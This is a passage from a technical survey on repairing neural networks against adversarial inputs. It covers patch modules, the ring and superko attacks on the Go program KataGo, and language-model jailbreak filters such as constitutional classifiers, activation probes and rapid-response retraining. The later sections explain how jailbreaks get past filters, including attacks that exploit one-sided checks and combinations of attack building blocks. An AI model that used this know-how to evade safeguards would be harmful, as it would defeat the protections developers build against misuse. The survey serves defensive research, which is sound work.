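Chi and colleagues acknowledge that PatchPro may choose the wrong modules when the original network misclassifies the input. For attacked inputs, they suggest first using a detector such as the one Wang, Dong and colleagues developed in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018).

This detector makes many slightly altered copies of the network, for example by inverting the activation of a few units, and counts how often the copies disagree with the original. On CIFAR-10, changing 0.5% of the units changed the label 5% of the time for clean pictures and 22% to 48% of the time for attacked ones, depending on the attack. The detector caught 90.6% of attacked pictures on CIFAR-10, using 86 copies on average, and 96.4% on MNIST.

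Wang and colleagues explain the difference by noting that most attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. These attacks therefore stop just past the boundary between classes, where a slight change to the network can flip the label back. The published rates are for fixed attacks, but an attacker who knows about the detector can continue farther past the boundary. The detector also only raises an alarm, whereas PatchPro needs the correct label to choose its modules.

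### Where large networks lose the proof

DeepPoly's bounds become too loose and too slow to compute in deep networks. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, Chi and colleagues therefore attach the modules near the end of the network, after it has reduced the image to a shorter list of features. The verifier then analyzes only the last layers.

PatchPro also needs the range of feature values that the attacker can produce. Calculating a range guaranteed to contain them all would be as hard as the original problem, so PatchPro estimates one. It attacks each known picture many times, records the features of the altered versions, and takes the smallest and largest value of each feature. A proof about the resulting box covers the sampled attacks, but another alteration within the same budget may produce features outside the box. Chi and colleagues state that these repairs have no provable guarantee.

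Even so, every known picture withstood AutoAttack in all the main tests on large networks, with no drawdown. These results also depend on the indicator, which supplies the right label for any input near a stored picture. Larger modules did worse. On one CIFAR-10 network at 4/255, with 50 attacked pictures, replacing the single linear layer with a module with three hidden layers lowered the result for other test pictures from 88.3% to 60.0%. Chi and colleagues suggest that the verifier's error builds up in the extra layers.

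### Repairs that come without a proof

Many repair methods do not use a verifier. In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, You, Mo and colleagues (2025) collected 36 methods for correcting wrong predictions and excluded 19 that they could not obtain, reproduce or adapt. They tested 16 of the rest under the same conditions. Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network corrected the most errors, and every kind of method did worse on larger networks. No single method gave the best repairs, improved accuracy and preserved robustness, fairness and previously correct predictions.

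A more recent method, SHARPEN, estimates how much each unit contributes to the errors, then searches by trial and error for new weights for the worst ones. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHARPEN beats CARE, an earlier search method, by up to 5.78% on a score that combines resistance to attacks with accuracy. This is only modest evidence in its favor, since CARE corrected none of the 1,000 attacked digits in Chi and colleagues' hardest test. But SHARPEN typically lowers accuracy by less than 2%, and Sun and colleagues point out that methods with formal guarantees often struggle with larger networks.

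*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged and corrects activations while the network is running. It first records which units are active, and how strongly, on clean and attacked inputs. It then switches off units that are active only under attack and moves the activations of other suspicious units towards their usual values on clean inputs. It keeps a correction only if accuracy under attack rises by more than clean accuracy falls.

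Each repair targets a particular attack. The table shows the accuracy of an MNIST network under five standard attacks with perturbation budgets of up to 0.3. FGSM takes a single gradient step, while PGD and APGD-DLR take many. SPSA and Square use only the network's outputs.

| Attack used for the repair | FGSM | PGD | APGD-DLR | SPSA | Square | Clean digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 5.9% | 3.5% | 40.6% | 4.1% | 38.4% | 97.7% |
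| FGSM | 73.1% | 73.8% | 50.3% | 80.2% | 40.5% | 97.1% |
| SPSA | 71.2% | 72.5% | 25.2% | 87.5% | 27.6% | 95.9% |
| Square | 9.0% | 5.9% | 61.7% | 10.5% | 58.3% | 97.6% |

Repairing against Square hardly helps against FGSM, PGD or SPSA. Repairing against SPSA makes the network more vulnerable to APGD-DLR and Square than before. An attacker who can choose among these attacks would limit the network repaired against SPSA to at most 25.2%, and the one repaired against Square to at most 5.9%. The repair against FGSM is the best of the three by this standard, at 40.5%, but none of the attacks was designed to get around the repair.

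The corrections worked less well on a larger CIFAR-10 network, so Ben Hmida and colleagues added a detector and applied the corrections only to inputs it flagged. Adversarial inputs that the detector misses are still classified by the unrepaired network. With the detector, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 63.3% under PGD and from 4.1% to 26.3% under APGD-DLR, while clean accuracy fell by about 2 to 3.5 points.

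### Short programs chosen at random

*Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, Static Analysis Symposium 2025) describes DefEnSyn, a system that inserts a short program just before the network's last layer. Each program has up to ten instructions, and each instruction overwrites one feature. For example, one instruction replaces feature 3 with feature 100 plus 3.267. The aim is to replace features that attacks disturb with more stable ones. DefEnSyn samples a million programs of each length and tests them on 750 training pictures. It keeps the 30 best programs that overwrite different sets of features, and picks one of them at random for each input.

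On an ImageNet network with 22 million weights, adding patch modules raised accuracy under the Square attack at 4/255 from 7.7% to 77.4%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 79.7% to 79.5%. Preparing the programs took one hour. Adversarial training took 49 hours and reached 52.0% accuracy under attack and 66.1% on clean pictures.

Most of the protection comes from choosing the program at random. With a single fixed program, accuracy under attack did not rise. The Square attack sends the network many slightly different pictures and keeps the changes that help. If the program changes from one query to the next, the attacker can't tell whether a better result came from the picture or from the program. When Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen generated a new random program for every input, without searching for good ones, clean accuracy on another network fell to 27.1%, but the attack lowered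 it only to 26.2%.

This helps against an attacker who has to experiment on the live service with a limited number of queries, but randomness doesn't remove the adversarial inputs. An attacker could send each picture several times and average the scores or, with access to the weights and programs, search for a picture that fools most of the 30 versions. The experiments on altered pictures covered only attackers without such access, using the attacks' default settings. The comparison therefore favours DefEnSyn, because adversarial training also protects against attackers who know the weights. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen describe their method as an empirical defence without a guarantee.

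The programs themselves can help when the attack is always the same. In one test, a small white square in the corner of a picture triggered a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, reducing its accuracy to 15.9%. A single fixed program raised accuracy to 43.1%, but choosing among 30 programs raised it only to 34.2%.

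## A Go program retrained after it was beaten

Most tests of a repaired network end after one round of repair and attack. KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go, has gone through several rounds since 2022. Each time its developers retrained it on positions from games it had lost, researchers trained a new opponent that beat it.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings, or points, of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores the points that their stones occupy or surround.

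KataGo's network estimates how good each move in a position is and who will win. KataGo also searches ahead before it moves. In each step of the search, called a visit, it follows a promising sequence of moves to a position it has not yet examined, runs the network there, and uses the result to revise its estimates for the earlier moves. With only 64 visits per move, the versions from late 2023 and 2024 play better than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

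### How the first attacks worked

The adversarial input here is a series of moves, and the threat model has no budget ε because the attacker may play any legal move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, assumed an attacker who can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its weights. They trained a second network by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo and learn only from its own moves, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. When this attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

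The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training for the equivalent of only 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor. It left a few stones inside areas that KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Under the usual rules for computer Go, those stones kept KataGo from scoring the areas, so the attacker passed too and won. Wang and colleagues patched this with a fixed rule that forbids KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

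The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before it lost the whole ring. An amateur would avoid this by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

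With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of games to this attacker. With ten million visits, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, strong programs it had never trained against. It is otherwise so weak that human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned its strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

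### Adding the lost positions to training

KataGo learns by playing against itself. In December 2022 its developers began to set up 0.08% of these games with a ring attack already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This is a patch by adversarial training, and it gives no proof of robustness. Against the May 2023 network, the original attacker won 119 of 2,050 games at one visit and none of 50 games at 32 visits.

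Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the patched networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked two later versions. The table shows the successive ring attacks. "Extra training" excludes the training of the earlier attacker that each new one started from, while the share of KataGo's own training includes it.

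| KataGo network | Extra training, GPU-days | Total as share of KataGo's training | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the patch | 2,223 | 10% | 97% | 72% (10 million) |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| May 2024 | 293 | 9% | 75% | 56% (65,536) |

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that uses no ring. It relies on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture, so a group that KataGo had effectively captured survives. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but was much weaker above about 1,000 visits.

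In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to the training games. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker shown in the last row of the table to build a larger, longer ring. The retraining had worked against the attacks it included, but KataGo still misjudged other rings.

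The patches made KataGo harder to beat. No later attacker matched the original's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, and Wang and colleagues needed more computation for each percentage point than against the unpatched network. But the training needed for a new attack did not rise steadily. The attack on the May 2024 network needed about a quarter as much extra training as the one before it and won more often, even though KataGo had been retrained further by then. The attack was also still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it.

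They suspect that the attacker trained against the December 2023 network had settled on an unusually narrow kind of ring. The May 2024 attacker did better even against that older network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with the earlier attacker's 27%. A low win rate may therefore mean only that the attack was poor, as happened with the detectors that looked strong until someone improved the attack.

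Copying a known attack can take far less effort than discovering it. After studying the May 2024 attacker's games, the team's Go expert beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt, again without computer help during play. The gift attack was harder to copy, and the expert managed it only against KataGo with a single visit.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

KataGo's developers had used few adversarial positions in training, partly to preserve its strength in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues gave the June 2022 network more adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, they retrained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. During retraining, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

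KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against each attacker it had trained on, but it rarely reached 100%. A repair with a proof would at least guarantee correct behavior on the cases in its repair set. The retraining also weakened ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original network beat the final one in 66% of games, although both were still far stronger than any human.

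The final network held up well against the first eight attackers but lost to new ones. The ninth attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two additional attackers that had no access to the intermediate networks. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. All three new attackers used rings. The first of the two additional attackers set up a ring with several weak links, then threatened one of them. KataGo defended the link instead of capturing one of the attacker's many exposed stones, and lost the whole ring on the next move.

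Finding attacks took much more compute than training the program to resist them. The nine rounds of retraining took 282 GPU-days, and the nine attacks took 5,114, or 18 times as much. The official patch probably took little compute too. KataGo's training between December 2022 and May 2024 took about 18,400 GPU-days, so even if half a percent of that went into adversarial positions, the patch would have taken about 90 GPU-days. This difference favours a developer who can update quickly after each new attack, as the operators of filters on language models try to do, although an update doesn't help in games that KataGo loses before it is released.

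The intermediate results also show how easily a patched network can appear safe. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight won few games once KataGo used 16 visits or more, but the ninth attacker later beat the networks from all three rounds, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck on weak versions of the attack.

### A different architecture

KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points. The program's developer suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety from local clues that fail on a large ring. Transformers can compare distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one with 16 layers from scratch. They used 563 GPU-days of self-play and no adversarial positions. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and a similar setup won two of three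 games against professionals.

The original ring attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, beat this one in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In one position on an 11 × 11 board, Black was winning because White's stones formed a vulnerable ring, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance at 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White dropped to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, it also judged the original position correctly.

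Convolution therefore cannot be the whole cause, although Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself rarely has to defend a ring against an opponent that is good at attacking rings.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues presented a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on human games. On 24 recorded games of the original attacker, the estimated chance of a successful attack was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one. This is a clear improvement, but only against a fixed attack.

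KataGo's official training run switched to transformers in August 2026, and its strongest network is now a transformer. The project describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, but it has reported no test against ring attacks in its updates. The result for the 2024 transformer suggests that the new architecture alone is unlikely to have solved the problem.

### Would more varied training have been enough?

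Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make exploiting KataGo take too much compute. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Since KataGo learns to resist any fixed attack with little compute, the obstacle may be the compute needed to produce enough different attacks.

Some of the results support this. The network from the nine rounds lost only 5% of its games to an attacker it had never faced, the one trained against the December 2023 KataGo. The official KataGo also learned to resist its second set of attack positions faster than the first. The nine rounds were less varied than their number suggests, because each attacker started from the previous one and all of them used rings.

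But resistance to that unfamiliar attacker improved only over the first four rounds and then levelled off. A human who can deal with one of these rings can deal with nearly all of them, because they are all the same problem to a human, but KataGo had to learn the variants more or less separately. A training collection might therefore need to include a great many variants. The gift attack, which has nothing to do with rings, suggests that the collection would also need kinds of attack that nobody has found yet.

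Finding failures with less computation would make a fairer test possible. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations a game-playing program handles badly and does not need to train an attacker first. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), two forms of adversarial training made programs that play a small game more resistant to newly trained attackers. Neither result comes from a game as complex as Go.

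So the experiments so far don't rule out that more varied training would work, but they show that nobody could tell from failed attacks alone when KataGo had received enough of that training. Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Every successful attack sets an upper limit on that amount, but failed attacks don't establish a lower limit.

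### Why nobody can certify KataGo

A certificate would provide the missing guarantee by covering every legal sequence of moves by an opponent. It could guarantee that KataGo never loses from a position that is winning with perfect play, but checking this requires knowing which positions those are. No certificate could guarantee that KataGo always wins, since one side must lose even with perfect play.

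Exact solutions exist only for tiny boards. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, solved the 5 × 5 board in 16 minutes, compared with 5.25 hours for the previous best program. Their largest boards have 30 points, while a full board has 361. Even for 7 × 7, KataGo's developers have only a large book of openings, which they believe but cannot prove is mostly optimal. Husna and Müller (2024) note that exact solvers otherwise work only on endgame puzzles with extra structure, such as those that split into independent parts.

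Superko is one reason for the difficulty. A solver normally saves work by storing the result for each position and reusing it when another sequence of moves leads there. Under superko, a move may be legal after one sequence and illegal after another, so the stored result may be wrong. Kharma and Schintke prove that a stored win remains valid if the new sequence meets certain conditions, mainly that it hasn't already produced a position that the winner needs to create. Superko can also change the winning margin. On a 4 × 7 board, the first player wins by 28 points under a simpler repetition rule but by only 12 under superko.

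A verifier for KataGo would have to consider every possible move only for the opponent, because KataGo's program determines its own replies. But with 200 legal moves per turn, ten of the opponent's turns allow about 10²³ sequences, and a game lasts much longer. At 4,096 visits, each of KataGo's replies also depends on thousands of runs of a network with at least 26 million weights. The verifiers described earlier have difficulty with a single run of far smaller networks.

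Researchers can still search for counterexamples. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) presents attacks on networks trained to continue game records. One attack picks the legal move most likely to make the network reply with an illegal one. An illegal reply proves that the network has not fully learned the rules, but failing to find one does not certify that it has.

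A patch can guarantee that a program won't make some narrow mistakes. The rule against early passing lets KataGo pass only when every other legal move would be inside its own safe area. This works because a program can calculate which areas are safe whatever the opponent does. The rule blocks the passing trick for any attacker, including one trained after the patch. No comparably simple test exists for rings, because whether a ring is in danger usually depends on moves that neither player has made yet.

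## Language models guarded by filters that are updated after attacks

A language model, which writes text in reply to a prompt, is supposed to refuse harmful requests. Go has exact rules for who has won, but no program can calculate from the words alone whether a request is harmful. A jailbreak is an adversarial input that makes the model give an answer its developer forbids. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden questions in a field, such as biological weapons. Developers train their models to refuse such questions, and the leading developers also put filters around the model that can block a prompt or cut off an answer. They update a filter when someone gets past it.

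### No natural distance and no formal definition

A certificate needs a region of inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in that region. For pictures, a small ℓ∞ budget gives a reasonable region, because changing every colour value slightly leaves a cat looking like a cat. Text has no comparable distance, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and translating it changes every word but preserves the meaning. WARP's certified distances avoid this problem only because they apply to numbers inside the network.

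The property is just as hard to state. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) prepared 180 technical requests for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of four leading models. The requests were meant to be harmful whatever the reason for asking. Two specialists rated each one, and in chemistry and explosives they partly disagreed about which were workable and harmful, because the same materials and procedures also have legitimate uses.

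Harm can also depend on the date. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. One of its examples is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021 this would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today it scores zero, because every scanner detects it. The model's output is the same in both cases, so a verifier that examined only the output could not distinguish them.

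### What certified defences for text prove

Certificates for text exist, but for narrow threat models, such as an attacker who can replace only a limited number of words. For this threat model, Zeng and colleagues proposed a defence in 2021 that resembles the masking used against stickers. It makes many copies of the text, hides most of the words in each at random, classifies what is left, and takes a vote over the results.

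Suppose a text has 100 words, each copy keeps ten, and the attacker replaces three. A copy that keeps none of the replaced words is the same as before the attack, and the chance of this is

(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 72.7%.

The attack can therefore shift the vote by at most 27.3 percentage points. With two classes, a label that wins more than 77.3% of the vote is guaranteed to survive, subject to the same sampling error as in randomized smoothing. If the attacker can replace ten words, the vote may shift by up to 67 points, and even a unanimous vote is not enough for a guarantee. The classifier must also label each text from a tenth of its words. That may be enough to recognise an angry film review, but whether a technical question is dangerous can depend on a single term.

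*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) describes a defence against attackers who add text to a harmful prompt. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end, the defence runs a filter on the full prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by erasing the last token, the last two, and so on up to the last 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One version is the harmful prompt without the addition, so if the filter flags that prompt, the defence also rejects it with any addition of up to 20 tokens at the end.

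The proof works for any filter, but the defence has to run the filter 21 times instead of once. If the additions can be anywhere in the prompt, the defence has to try every combination of erased tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens with up to three additions, that means checking 166,751 versions. The extra checks also add false alarms, so a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean texts could reject up to 2.1% of clean prompts after 21 checks.

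Neither certificate covers attacks that rewrite the whole request, or the model's reply. The second also does not protect against harmful prompts that the filter misses when they are unmodified.

### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, replaced the missing definition of harm with rules in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. The rules list permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote questions and answers for each topic, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known kinds of attack. They trained two filters on these examples. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the rules, generate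 new examples and retrain the filters.

Researchers at Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One participant's apparent success involved a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter triggered.

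The prototype refused too many legitimate requests to be practical. A later version, built to block information about chemical weapons, stopped over 95% of the attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model's own refusals. It refused an extra 0.38% of real users' traffic and increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty, a public offer of rewards for finding flaws, turned up one universal jailbreak against this generation.

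### Reading both sides of the conversation

Further attacks showed that the design was weak because each filter checked only one side of the conversation. A harmful answer could look innocent without the question. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) presented a successor that checks the answer together with the prompt.

The attacks that had worked also made the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets an answer this way may get a wrong one. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less, so Cunningham and colleagues don't treat the loss of accuracy as a defence.

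The new filter cut the rate of serious jailbreaks by about half but took 50% more computation than the old pair. To make it cheaper, the researchers put a smaller filter in front of it. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes a share e of exchanges to the second, then

average cost = c₁ + e · c₂.

The small filter used about a third as much compute as the large one and sent it about 10% of exchanges, so the average compute per exchange was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of the large filter alone. The small filter can raise many false alarms because they lead only to a second check, not a refusal.

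Most of the remaining computation came from the first stage, so the researchers replaced it with a probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that the language model already computes as it writes. In a worked example by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate filter needs 8 billion. With a first stage that needs almost no extra computation and passes 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, the average falls to 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43.

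Training the probe was less simple, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to be suspicious of harmless openings. The training therefore weights the loss at each token t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens),

where zₜ is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens. If the scores at three points are −4, −3 and 3, the last one gets 99.7% of the weight. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts the weight on whichever token looks most suspicious, which teaches the probe to avoid false alarms.

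For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the separate filter. The combination did better than either score alone on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, because the probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes.

The design also falls outside the impossibility theorem by Ball and colleagues, which covers fast filters that see a prompt before the model does. The probe uses the model's own computation, and both stages can wait for the model's answer. The filters could still fail for other reasons.

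The table compares four systems. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computation relative to the old pair | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
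| One filter for both | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single filter for both sides. Some of that reduction comes from newer models and better software, which alone cut the large filter's computation by a factor of three.

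Anthropic says the refusal rate fell 87%, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. The improvement appears smaller in the table, where the researchers' own version of the old pair refused only 0.073% of queries. Anthropic also calls 0.05% the rate for harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, so the false-positive rate is probably a little lower. In a million queries, the filter would refuse about 500, and if 100 of those were real attacks, four fifths of the refusals would still be false positives.

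### What 1,736 hours of testing can show

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, this result makes it unlikely that people of similar skill would find one more often than about once every 580 hours. The universal jailbreaks found against the old pair took an average of 27 hours each. An attacker who needs hundreds of hours may give up or attract attention, so the test is good evidence that the system protects against people like the testers.

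This result is weaker evidence about attackers with better tools. The bug bounty for the two-stage system without the probe also found no universal jailbreak, but expert attackers outside the bounty then found several. Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. As with the Go program, a failed search did not give a reliable lower limit on the effort a better search would need.

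The differences in the table are also less certain than they look. The final system had one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, while the old pair had 13 in 695,000. If both were equally easy to break and attempts were independent, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the new system about 15% of the time. Testers build on what worked before, so attempts are not really independent, and the researchers also changed the questions and rewards between tests. The saving in computation is much better established than the gain in robustness over the earlier designs.

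The test also covered only one subject, weapons of mass destruction, and its scoring counted only high-risk jailbreaks. Someone who needs only one question answered would not need a universal jailbreak.

### Updating a filter from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that some attacks will succeed and aim to block a whole family of attacks soon after the first few examples appear. In the main step, which they call proliferation, a language model reads one successful attack, summarises how it works, and writes similar attacks for other forbidden requests. The developer then trains the filter on these variants together with ordinary prompts. In the terms used for weight repair, the variants are a repair set, and extra refusals of ordinary prompts are the drawdown.

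The experiments used six families of attack, three language models and a filter with eight billion weights. The researchers generated 1,000 variants from one example of each family. After they retrained the filter, the success rate fell by an average of 99.6% for new attacks from the same families and 93.6% for attacks that deliberately differed from the examples. If 50 of 100 attacks had worked before, an average of 0.2 of the first kind and 3.2 of the second would still work. The researchers set the filter's threshold so that it refused no more of the calibration prompts than before.

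They also tried four other ways of using the variants. In one, a language model wrote search patterns that match suspicious text. These patterns stopped familiar attacks almost as well as the retrained filter did, but they did much worse on altered attacks. Generating more variants improved the retrained filter greatly, while using a more capable model to write them helped less.

The 93.6% is encouraging, but it describes altered versions of six known families and doesn't predict what happens when someone invents a new one. The researchers also chose the alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something works.

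Rapid response also depends on the developer's ability to recognise successful attacks afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes one way to do this. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It reports whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm was involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

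With Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for refusals, but people can use the priority scores to choose which conversations to read. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped them improve other filters.

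The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so harmful conversations that both miss don't lower it. The attacker may also have just fooled the same model that assesses the conversation, and an attack that changes how it judges the request could affect the assessment too.

Developers can also look for attacks themselves. Anthropic completed an automated attack system in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company aimed for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of all its bug bounty participants, and compared it with bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Attacks found by outsiders are harder to collect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and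 reliable way to report one.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

A dollar figure allows comparisons between companies that describe their filters in different ways. Timm and colleagues, at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks of known attacks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced attacker had put together. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 forbidden requests in any one of five domains. To save money, they tried each combination on eight requests, then on 24, and ran the full set only for those that did well.

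The table gives the results from July 2026. The cost is the average for finding one universal jailbreak by random search with FAR.AI's tools.

| Model | Random combinations that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert combinations that were universal (of 500) | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
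| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, for attacks that help only with hacking, the cost for Grok 4.5 was only $24. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the gap between companies. The automatic graders missed 23.6% of the successes that human labellers found and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the totals for the weaker models are probably too low.

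Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.3%, so 100 million combinations could still contain some 300,000 of them. The cost for the two strongest models is therefore a lower limit, and it applies only to random search with these building blocks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies, because running them across the whole test would have been too expensive. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

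Timm and colleagues rewrote the published attacks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. The underlying ideas still worked, which suggests that a patch aimed at one prompt gives little protection and that Peng and colleagues were right to generate variants. Patches may also work better in some subjects than in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the newer model did no better or did worse.

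In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given in December 2025, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that testers had broken every leading system they tried, but that the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. General ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance across models. Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort, which is consistent with the gap that FAR.AI found between companies with similarly capable models.

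### Filters and the decision to release a model

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research organisation GovAI, groups current practice into five measures. Developers remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, control who has access, and test it before release. The tests help developers decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. The five measures do not include formal certification.

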